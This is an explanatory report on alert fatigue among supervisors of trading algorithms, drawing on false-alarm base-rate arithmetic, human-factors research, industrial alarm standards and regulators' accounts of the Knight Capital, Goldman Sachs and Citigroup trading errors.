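When faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, so a high share of false alerts does not prove that the software is badly built. Psychologists have studied how people respond to unreliable alarms, and plant engineers have spent decades trying to reduce the number of alarms operators receive. None of this research involved people who supervise trading algorithms, so it applies to trading desks only by analogy.

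### Why most alerts can be false

The positive predictive value of an alert system is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives this share from three numbers: the proportion of checks in which there is a fault (f), the proportion of faults that trigger an alert (h), and the proportion of healthy checks that trigger one by mistake (a). A check produces a true alert with probability h × f and a false one with probability a × (1 − f). Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives:

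positive predictive value = (h × f) ÷ [h × f + a × (1 − f)]

Imagine a desk whose software makes 10,000 automatic checks in an eight-hour day. One check in 1,000 meets a fault, and the software catches 99 per cent of faults. The table compares two false-alarm rates:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| False alerts a day | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| All alerts a day | 109.8 | 19.9 |
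| Average time between alerts | 4.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 50% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the software is right in 99 per cent of its checks, yet 91 per cent of its alerts are false. Even if it caught every fault instead of 99 per cent of them, only about 9 per cent of alerts would be real. Making the algorithm more reliable would make the alerts less trustworthy, because if faults became half as common, only about 5 per cent of alerts would be real.

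The second column assumes that the firm has found a better detector. If it only raises the threshold on the old one, it will also miss more faults. Under the bell-curve model that psychologists use for human watchers, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent would lower the share of faults caught from 99 to about 94 per cent. The desk would miss roughly three faults in a five-day week instead of one every two weeks.

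Ten faults a day is also a lot. An earlier example assumed one serious fault every 20 working days, or one in 200,000 checks at this desk. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about one alert in 2,000 would be real.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

When false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote a book about it in 1984, threatened volunteers with electric shocks, then cancelled the threat, and found that they reacted less fearfully to the next warning. In 1995 Getty and colleagues found that volunteers busy with another task responded more slowly to warnings when a smaller share of them was real.

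In a study reported the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75 per cent of alarms are real and a person scores a point for each correct decision. Over 100 alarms, responding to every one earns an average of 75 points. Probability matching, which here means responding to a random 75 per cent, earns an average of 62.5 points (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 per alarm).

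It could be much worse at the imaginary desk. If looking into an alert takes 30 seconds of the supervisor's time, worth 50p, checking all 110 costs the firm £55 a day. With a 9 per cent chance that each alert is real, checking pays for itself if catching a real fault saves more than about £5.60. A supervisor who checked only a random 9 per cent of alerts would look into ten a day and find about one of the ten faults.

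But traders can often check whether an alert is real, which many volunteers could not do. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 people, published in 2014. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most of them left many alarms unanswered. When they could look at the underlying data, this effect was much smaller, even if checking took some effort. A heavier workload changed how they dealt with the alarms.

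These results suggest that supervisors will keep checking alerts that are usually false if they can compare the algorithm's price with the market price in a few seconds. They are more likely to stop checking if they have to search a database, or if they are writing code when an alert arrives.

### Responding to alerts and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting, or not checking, when it is silent. A supervisor who investigates a frozen-price alert is complying, while one who leaves the price feed unchecked because no alert has appeared is relying.

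In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed faults should reduce reliance. The system at the imaginary desk catches 99 per cent of faults, but about nine in ten of its alerts are false, so a supervisor might sensibly trust its silence and doubt its alerts. The same supervisor could develop both automation complacency, by trusting the silence too much, and alert fatigue, by paying too little attention to the alerts.

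The two kinds of trust are less separate in practice. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave volunteers a tracking task and an imperfect aid that monitored a system for them. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only their reliance, while one that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more. People who keep seeing false alerts may conclude that the whole alert system is bad and start checking everything themselves.

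A firm might therefore deal with more faults by using a slightly less sensitive detector. Suppose a supervisor acts on 60 per cent of real alerts when only 9 per cent of all alerts are real, and on 90 per cent when about half are. These response rates are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own. With the sensitive setting, the desk deals with 0.99 × 0.60, or 59 per cent, of its faults. With the higher threshold, it deals with 0.94 × 0.90, or 85 per cent. A setting that looks safer in a software test may be less safe once a person has to respond to the alerts.

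### The 70 per cent threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that people do better without an automated aid when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, apparently because they kept depending on poor aids to free themselves for other tasks.

The 70 per cent threshold refers to how often the aid's diagnosis is right, not to the share of alerts that are real. The software at the imaginary desk is right 99 per cent of the time, well above the threshold, but only 9 per cent of its alerts are real. A firm therefore cannot use the 70 per cent figure to show that its alerts are good enough, or that it should switch off any alert that is false more than 30 per cent of the time. The figure is also an average across different laboratory tasks. An alert that takes little effort to check and occasionally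 prevents a disaster may be worth having even if it is nearly always false.

### Do professionals stop responding?

Evidence from air traffic control goes against the simple version of the cry-wolf effect. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

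The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so the alert was a second source of information. A supervisor who follows her algorithms closely is in a similar position, while one who writes code until an alert sounds is more like the volunteers whose only information was the alarm.

How people respond to a false alarm also depends on whether they can see what caused it. In a driving simulator, Lees and Lee found in 2007 that warnings with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance, but that unnecessary warnings with an understandable cause did not. A trader can see why an alert went off when the whole market fell by 3 per cent, even if she doesn't need to act on it. That alert may do less harm than one that appears at random, but it would still take up her time if it went off every day.

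Hospitals have produced the most research on alert fatigue at work. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some failed to notice alerts, some dismissed them after recognising a keyword or the layout, and others were exhausted by interpreting them. Repeated, irrelevant or simultaneous alerts bothered them more than the total number did. Time pressure, night work and seeing colleagues click alerts away made the problem worse, and alerts sent to a whole team seemed to be no one's particular responsibility. Some doctors found an alert a useful reminder even when they overrode it, so Newton argues that override rates alone cannot measure alert fatigue. A trading firm that counted dismissed pop-ups would have the same difficulty. The study relies on the doctors' own accounts and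 did not check them against records of what they did.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Plant operators can also fail to respond because alarms arrive faster than they can read them. An electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

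The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported on the accident in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in the plant and eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. Operators kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. The report also notes that the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process, and that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

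In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system displayed 87 per cent of its roughly 2,000 alarms as high priority, although many only gave information, so the operators could not use the priority labels to decide what to read first.

Milford Haven is better evidence about alarm floods than about the cry-wolf effect. Even if all 275 alarms had been true, two people could not have understood them in 11 minutes. A high positive predictive value helps little when one fault sets off hundreds of true alarms. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, an offshore industry article, describes operators who effectively abandon the alarm system during a flood of alarms and acknowledge them without looking.

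Operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms, which normally arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance. During one incident, there were 8,500 alarms. Explosions at the plant on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks.

### How many alarms can an operator handle?

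HSE commissioned Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson to study how chemical plants and power stations managed their alarms. In *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997), they reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited and said that proven ways to improve them already existed. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, their full report for HSE concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable. In *Alarming performance* (1998), they warned that poor alarm systems could lead operators to miss critical events and had contributed to several major accidents.

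Much of their work went into EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of industrial companies. Its best-known benchmarks concern the average number of alarms that one operator receives when the plant is running steadily:

| Average alarm rate | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
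| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The guide classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. Milford Haven's operators received about 250 alarms per ten minutes near the end.

The 2016 edition of the American standard, ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures: about 150 alarms a day per operator are very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 are the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. The standard also suggests giving about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high.

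The British regulator HSE, in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, recognises BS EN 62682 as good practice. BS EN 62682 is the British version of an international standard that grew out of ISA-18.2. Plants don't always follow the standards' recommendations. Guy's undergraduate dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (2016), found that high-priority alarms made up five to six times the share that the standards allow. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives the industry's average rate as two to four alarms every ten minutes, while ISA-18.2 recommends one or two.

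By these benchmarks, the imaginary desk's alert every 4.4 minutes would be close to manageable, which shows the weakness of counting alarms. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 to define an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. Ninety-one per cent of the desk's alerts would not meet that definition. Operators at the Australian plant also ignored their alarms, although 300 to 400 a day is near the limit that ISA-18.2 considers manageable if one operator receives them all.

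It is hard to judge whether an alarm is useful. EEMUA 191 includes a questionnaire, first published by Bransby and Jenkinson, in which operators sort alarms into five categories: required action, called for a check, noted, of little use, and nuisance. Atkinson tested the questionnaire on qualified operators at a British plant. Thirteen of them went through one simulated series of faults, and he analysed answers from six who went through another.

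The operators saw the same alarms in the same order but often disagreed about their usefulness. All 13 said one alarm required action. For another, five chose "action", three "check", two "noted", two "little use" and one "nuisance". Atkinson measured their agreement at 0.18 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

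The formula for positive predictive value assumes that every alert is either true or false. But if experienced operators cannot agree whether an alarm needed action, one trader's classifications of a desk's alerts may reflect that trader's judgement as much as the alerts themselves. Atkinson also criticises safety studies that assume, without real justification, that an operator will respond correctly to nine alarms in ten.

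### How nuclear operators change their alarms

In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns report a field study of two nuclear plants during normal operation. They found that operators do much more than receive alarms and either respond or not, which is how most of the research so far describes their role.

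Something on the operators' displays was nearly always changing or in alarm, often because of maintenance or a faulty instrument. The operators had to work out which changes mattered, rather than search for a faint signal on an otherwise quiet display as volunteers do in vigilance experiments. To judge whether a reading was normal, they needed to know what was going on in the plant that day.

They therefore altered the control room to make monitoring easier. They made important readings stand out, for instance by leaving open the door of the recorder that plotted one. They reduced distracting, meaningless changes. They also created their own alerts. For example, an operator filling a tank could change an alarm's threshold so that it sounded when the tank was nearly full, and do something else in the meantime.

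Later fieldwork covered a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports about 88 hours of observation of 11 operators, who actively kept their workload manageable. They also needed to know more about the interface than operators in older control rooms did. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) examines how the change in technology affected monitoring.

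Traders who set their own blotter colours and phone alerts are doing something similar. Some people may cope with alert systems that look hopeless on paper because they have learned which alerts mean something and have made better ones. But a threshold changed for one task is dangerous if nobody changes it back, and a colleague who takes over may not know what the new alert is for. Firms that stop traders from changing risk limits avoid this danger but also prevent some useful adjustments.

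### Plant operators and algorithm supervisors compared

A plant engineer can often work out an alarm threshold from a physical limit. The alarm has to sound early enough for the operator to act:

threshold = limit − speed of change × time needed to respond

A tank's capacity doesn't change from day to day. If the tank fills by one percentage point a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to prevent an overflow, the alarm should sound when the tank is 90 per cent full.

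Normal behaviour in a market changes from day to day. Suppose an alert goes off when a price moves by more than three times its usual standard deviation. If price moves follow a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of harmless moves will trigger it. If the market becomes twice as volatile and nobody changes the threshold, that rises to 13 per cent. With a check every three seconds, the supervisor will get a false alarm about every 22 seconds instead of every 18 minutes, just when she has the most to do. Software can adjust the threshold to recent volatility, but may then treat a faulty algorithm's wild trading as normal. Conditions in plants also change, such as during start-ups and maintenance, so markets differ from them in degree.

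Plant operators also have the advantage of published standards for how many alarms they should receive and how to rank them. British and EU trading rules do not limit the number of alerts, and trading firms choose their own sounds and thresholds. The plant operators' advantage is limited, though, since the refinery at Milford Haven gave high priority to most of its alarms and operators disagree about which alarms are useful. A small trading firm whose supervisors wrote the software might fix a bad alert faster than a refinery would.

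Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. Suppose a trading firm will accept a loss of £50,000 and a supervisor needs five minutes to understand a fault and stop the algorithm. If the algorithm loses £1,000 a minute, the same formula puts the alert at £45,000. If it loses £1 million a minute, the firm loses £5 million in those five minutes, and no loss threshold is low enough. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm, according to Human Factors 101.

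A trading firm can have software stop the algorithm instead, but false alarms would still occur. If every alert at the imaginary desk stopped the algorithm and a supervisor needed five minutes to check and restart it, 100 false alerts would take 500 minutes to clear, longer than the 480-minute day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, false alerts would still idle the algorithm for about 50 minutes, which might cost more than the faults that the stops prevented. A firm therefore has to reserve automatic stops for conditions that harmless trading almost never produces, and leave the more doubtful ones to a person.

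## What happened when trading firms missed or overrode warnings?

Regulators in America and Britain have published accounts of how staff responded to warnings during large, costly errors at Knight Capital in 2012, Goldman Sachs in 2013 and Citigroup in 2022. Not all of these staff supervised algorithms. At Knight, senior staff and technologists tried to deal with the fault. At Citigroup, a trader typed in an order for an algorithm to execute, and separate monitoring desks should have caught the mistake.

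A warning can fail in four ways. The system may raise no alert, because nobody programmed one or because the alert is broken. The alert may go to someone who has no reason to act on it. It may reach the right person but be hard to find among others. Or that person may see it and dismiss it. Alert fatigue could explain why someone dismisses an alert or stops looking for the important line in a long list, but it can't explain why a system raised no alert.

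### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the firm's loss to an old program called Power Peg.

Power Peg was a program on the servers of Knight's order router, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The program had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counting step to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

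In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old program, Power Peg, and reused the marker that had once switched it on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Any marked order that reached the missed server would start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

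The first sign came at about 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". The router was processing some early orders at the time. The system sent 97 of these emails before 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC does not give the recipients' jobs, so it is unclear whether any of them supervised the router. Nobody acted on the emails before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

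Knight Capital may have missed the emailed error messages in 2012 because nobody was assigned to read them, an explanation that fits the SEC's findings. According to the news service MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013), the firm "ignored error messages", which sounds as if people read the emails and decided they didn't matter.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for them after they had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

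When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw on the firm's main risk monitor that positions were building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The monitor depended entirely on people watching it. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display any limits, so staff had to remember that the account's limit was $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

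Knight's losses continued after staff noticed that something was wrong. In terms of situation awareness, they had perceived the problem but did not understand it. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had also given its technologists no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because marked orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

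Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

Knight had already received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading began on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

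### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Knight had no automatic block that could stop its router. Goldman Sachs did have blocks on its options orders, but an employee lifted them.

The bank kept a stock of possible options trades that it would make only if a customer's order matched. After a software change, a configuration error turned these into live orders priced at $1, and the bank sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. Its systems automatically blocked outgoing messages when they became too frequent. In a summary of its order against the bank, the SEC (2015) reported that an employee lifted several of these blocks, and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the bank's policies.

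Staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' legal commentary *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The employee worked in a unit called "Mission Control", which monitored the bank's trading systems, so his job resembled that of an algorithm supervisor. He believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

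Goldman lost $38 million. The loss could have reached $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors.

An automatic block stops orders and also warns staff that something may be wrong. The Goldman employee evidently noticed the blocks, since he lifted them. He may have learned to clear them after seeing many trip on harmless bursts of orders, which would be alert fatigue, or he may have misunderstood the rules. The SEC's summary doesn't mention any earlier false alarms.

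### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators, the FCA and the PRA, each described Citigroup's error in a *Final Notice* (2024). On a bank holiday morning, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk of a client's trade. The trader planned to enter the whole basket of shares in an order system, which would pass it to an algorithm to sell gradually over the day.

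| Time (a.m. unless stated) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.48 | The desk that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders handed over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 8.54 | The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars, which created a basket worth $444 billion |
| 8.56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings; the trader overrode all those that could be overridden, then confirmed a basket worth $196 billion |
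| 8.56.40 to 8.56.46 | The execution system raised 284 alerts about large orders |
| Within five minutes of the first sales | An index of European shares stood just over 4 per cent below its previous close |
| 9.07 | The trader opened a risk screen and saw a large, fast-growing short position |
| 9.10.30 | The trader cancelled the order after several attempts |
| 9.31 | A second monitoring team emailed the covering desk about the incident |
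| About 1.30 p.m. | Having received no reply, the second team followed up |

The trader did check the size of the basket. One box on the screen normally showed the basket's value, calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index's last closing price. That morning the price feed was down, so the system used −1 instead of $7,684.40, and the box showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total. By trusting the wrong box, the trader made something like an error of commission.

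The pop-up appeared just after this false reassurance. It showed 18 of its 711 lines, and reading the rest required scrolling through 39 more screens. Sixty-five lines concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and a trader could dismiss them all without scrolling by clicking "Override soft warnings" once. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the total could not be found.

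It is harder to blame bad design for the trader clicking "OK" on the next pop-up, which was a final confirmation. It showed the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, with no long list to hide them. That value was some 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell.

Automatic controls did most of the work of limiting the damage:

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444bn |
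| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value, but the rest was still more than 400 times the intended sale. Because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

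A hard limit on a basket's total value would have cancelled the whole basket. The bank's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none.

Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15 per cent since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

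Elsewhere in the bank, equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in their price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the PRA does not report why the traders made them, so this is weak evidence that traders adjust limits to avoid interruptions.

### The people who were meant to be watching

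The 284 alerts appeared almost at once, in keeping with the legal duty to monitor trading in real time. They went to a desk that normally watched outside clients' orders, not suspensions of the bank's own orders. According to the PRA, the display showed that all the alerts came from a single desk and trader. The covering desk did not escalate them.

As share prices fell, its staff telephoned other desks, searched the newswires for a cause and answered clients' questions. They did not at first connect the fall with their own bank, and a senior manager told them of the mistake after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA found that the desk they were covering for was understaffed, with one job vacant for a year.

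The second monitoring team had its own software, which filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders and so hid nearly all the evidence that something large had gone wrong. The team's email came 20 minutes after the trader had fixed the problem. The other set of monitors was busy with the consequences of the error, so Citigroup got less protection from having two sets than the arrangement was meant to provide.

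The trader found the mistake partly by luck, while checking at 9.07 that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short one of $800 million that was growing fast. As at Knight, the fault showed up as a position on a screen, but this trader could work out within minutes where the position came from and knew which order to cancel.

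### Sorting the failures

The PRA also describes three smaller incidents at Citigroup. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to place offsetting orders to buy and sell them at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The desk monitoring rejections saw the alert for the purchase, split the order in two and submitted 2 million shares of it before the closing auction ended. It did not see the alert for the sale until the auction was over. Its software did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size or urgency, and staff worked through them in sequence. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

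In May 2021, while handling a single client's order, Citigroup's router sent an exchange more than a million orders, at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, so the bank's monitoring staff received no alert. The exchange noticed at 2.27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2.45.

The remaining incident happened in November 2020, when a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion mistake closed a pop-up about price limits. A faulty software update had applied the limits to the bank's own trades as well as to clients' orders.

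| | No alert | Wrong person | Buried | Seen and dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Risk monitor raised none | Emails to staff who did not review them | Not shown | Not shown |
| Goldman, 2013 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Blocks lifted |
| Citigroup, 2018 | | | Rejected sale | |
| Citigroup, 2020 | | | | Pop-up about price limits |
| Citigroup, 2021 | Check switched off by a bug | | | |
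| Citigroup, 2022 | Suspensions hidden by a filter | Alerts to a covering desk | Basket warning at the end of 711 lines | Soft warnings and final confirmation |

Some of these cases could go in another column. Knight's emails were not designed as alerts, so there was arguably no alert at all, only information that might have become one. Citigroup's covering desk was formally the right recipient because it had accepted responsibility eight minutes earlier, but it was the wrong one in practice if its staff did not expect such alerts or know what to do with them. If they saw the alerts and thought them unimportant, the failure belongs in the last column, but the regulators did not establish whether anyone looked.

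### Was it alert fatigue?

An ignored alert does not prove alert fatigue, because people also ignore alerts when they are busy, don't understand them or think someone else is dealing with them. To show fatigue, an investigator would have to link the poor response to earlier alerts that needed no action.

Knight's emails fail this test. Staff may have stopped reading such messages after years of useless ones, or may never have read them. The SEC does not report how many similar emails staff had received before 1 August.

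The evidence is slightly against fatigue on Citigroup's covering desk. Its staff did not usually handle the bank's own suspensions, so they had less chance to grow tired of them. They may have been used to harmless alerts about clients' orders, which they watched with the same software, but their unfamiliar duties and the clients' calls are enough to explain what happened.

The trader's override looks more like fatigue, but 711 warnings arriving at once are closer to an alarm flood. Fatigue depends on what the trader had seen on earlier days. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, while the soft warning for a single order began at $50 million, so a correct order should have produced few warnings about size, if any. Hundreds of them should have looked strange to anyone who read even a few lines. The trader might have read none, either from a habit of clicking through the pop-up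 or from having just checked the total and felt sure of it.

The best evidence of alert fatigue comes from the minor incident of November 2020. The trader who closed the pop-up indicated that traders received it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This suggests that traders on the same desk, using the same system, were already getting alerts that needed no action 18 months before the large error, but it is one trader's explanation of his or her own mistake. Traders could also read in the pop-up that some orders would carry a client's price limit, but not that this was a fault, so a fresh and careful reader might have closed it too.

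Records of how traders dealt with earlier pop-ups could have provided better evidence. Suppose traders on a desk receive 1,000 pop-ups in a year and override 990. If those 990 were harmless, the figure shows only that the limits were badly set. A sign of fatigue would be that, after weeks with many false warnings, traders overrode more of the real ones or spent less time on each pop-up. Citigroup's auditors found in 2020 that managers of its European cash equities business did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate. These traders used the same order system, so the bank may never have checked for such changes.

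Alert fatigue is therefore plausible at Citigroup and possible at Goldman, but it is unproven at all three firms. The cases also provide little evidence about boredom. Knight's crisis began as the market opened, and Citigroup's trader made the mistake in the middle of a task. The regulators don't report that anyone in either case had been watching a quiet screen for hours.

### Why disasters are a poor sample

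Regulators investigate when something has gone badly wrong, so they seldom describe warnings that people heeded. Suppose supervisors across the industry receive 1,000 alerts about serious faults in a year and act properly on 990. Of the ten they miss, two lead to losses large enough for an investigation. Both reports will describe a missed warning, although supervisors missed only 1 per cent. If they had missed 100, there might be 20 such reports, but a reader still could not work out the rate without knowing the total number of alerts. Investigations also seldom cover missed warnings that do no harm, for instance because the faulty algorithm happens to make a profit.

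Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented its loss if it had built the emails into its monitoring. That is probably right, since the fault triggered the emails and they named the program responsible. But on the morning of 1 August, someone would have had to recognise them as important among whatever other automatic messages Knight's systems produced, and the SEC doesn't say how many of those there were.

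The regulators had to decide whether each firm's controls met the rules, so they did not need to know how tired a trader was or how many pop-ups he had closed that week. By contrast, the investigators of Northwest Flight 188 wanted to know why two pilots had stopped paying attention. All three trading firms settled, and Knight and Goldman did so without admitting or denying the findings.

The PRA's notice gives a rare view of small errors that somebody caught before they became disasters. The trader who closed the pop-up in November 2020 noticed that the orders were taking too long to execute, talked to a colleague and removed the limit, and the bank suffered only a minor loss. Outsiders would probably never have heard of this incident if the PRA had not included it in its case over the much larger error of 2022.

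## How often does inattention lie behind trading errors?

An incident log covers many more errors than regulators investigate, including small ones and ones caught in time. Meghan Leaver built such a log at an energy trading firm where she worked while studying for a doctorate. She and her colleagues attributed between 8 and 28 per cent of the reported errors at least partly to poor attention, depending on the study. Most of these errors came from people entering or processing trades, so the figures describe traders and support staff in general. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada have tested people on a task much closer to supervising an algorithm, but only in a simulation.

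### An incident log on a trading floor

The log, called FINANS, was a web form. Staff reported incidents voluntarily and could stay anonymous. They chose some details from menus and described the event in their own words. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human factors in financial trading*, define an incident as any event that caused, or could have caused, a loss or an unwanted exposure to risk.

The energy firm made about 37,500 trades a year, or roughly 150 per working day, so people had time to enter, check and confirm individual trades. Knight Capital's faulty router made 150 trades in about a tenth of a second.

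A coder read each report and marked which of six kinds of problem had contributed: slips and lapses, situation awareness, teamwork, leadership, decision-making, and the interaction between people and computers. A slip is an action not carried out as intended, such as typing an extra zero. A lapse is a failure of memory or concentration, such as forgetting to record a trade. Each kind of problem had narrower headings. "Attention", under situation awareness, covered distraction, poor concentration, and attention that was divided or too narrowly focused.

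To test whether trading staff could use the scheme, Leaver and Reader gave 19 of them 90 minutes of training and asked them to code 20 reports. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.84 for the six broad categories but only 0.45 for the narrower headings. They found it easier to agree that someone had poor situation awareness than to agree on whether that person was distracted or had misread the information.

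Between January 2013 and January 2015, staff submitted about 750 usable reports, equivalent to 1.08 per cent of the firm's trades. Leaver coded all of them and found slips or lapses in 61 per cent, problems with situation awareness in 51 per cent and problems with teamwork in 40 per cent. The percentages total more than 100 because one incident could have several causes.

About 70 per cent of the incidents were near misses, errors caught before they caused a loss or a breach. Slips on their own were usually caught, presumably because an extra zero looks odd to the next person who handles the trade. Poor situation awareness and poor teamwork occurred together more often in the errors that got through.

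### How many were failures of attention?

Leaver classed 213 of the 750 incidents, or 28 per cent, under attention, more than under any other narrow heading. Some incidents under slips and lapses could also count as inattention. She put 39 down to distraction and 74 to routine tasks, a heading that includes loss of concentration. If none of these overlapped with the 213, the total would be 326, or 43 per cent.

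The figure also depends on who reads the reports. Reader independently coded half of them, and his agreement with Leaver about attention was 0.57. This measure, Cohen's kappa, compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater found an attention problem in 28 per cent of the 375 reports, or 105. By chance they would agree on 0.28² + 0.72², or about 60 per cent, of the reports. A kappa of 0.57 means they agreed on about 83 per cent. On these assumptions, each would have found no attention problem in nearly a third of the reports where the other found one.

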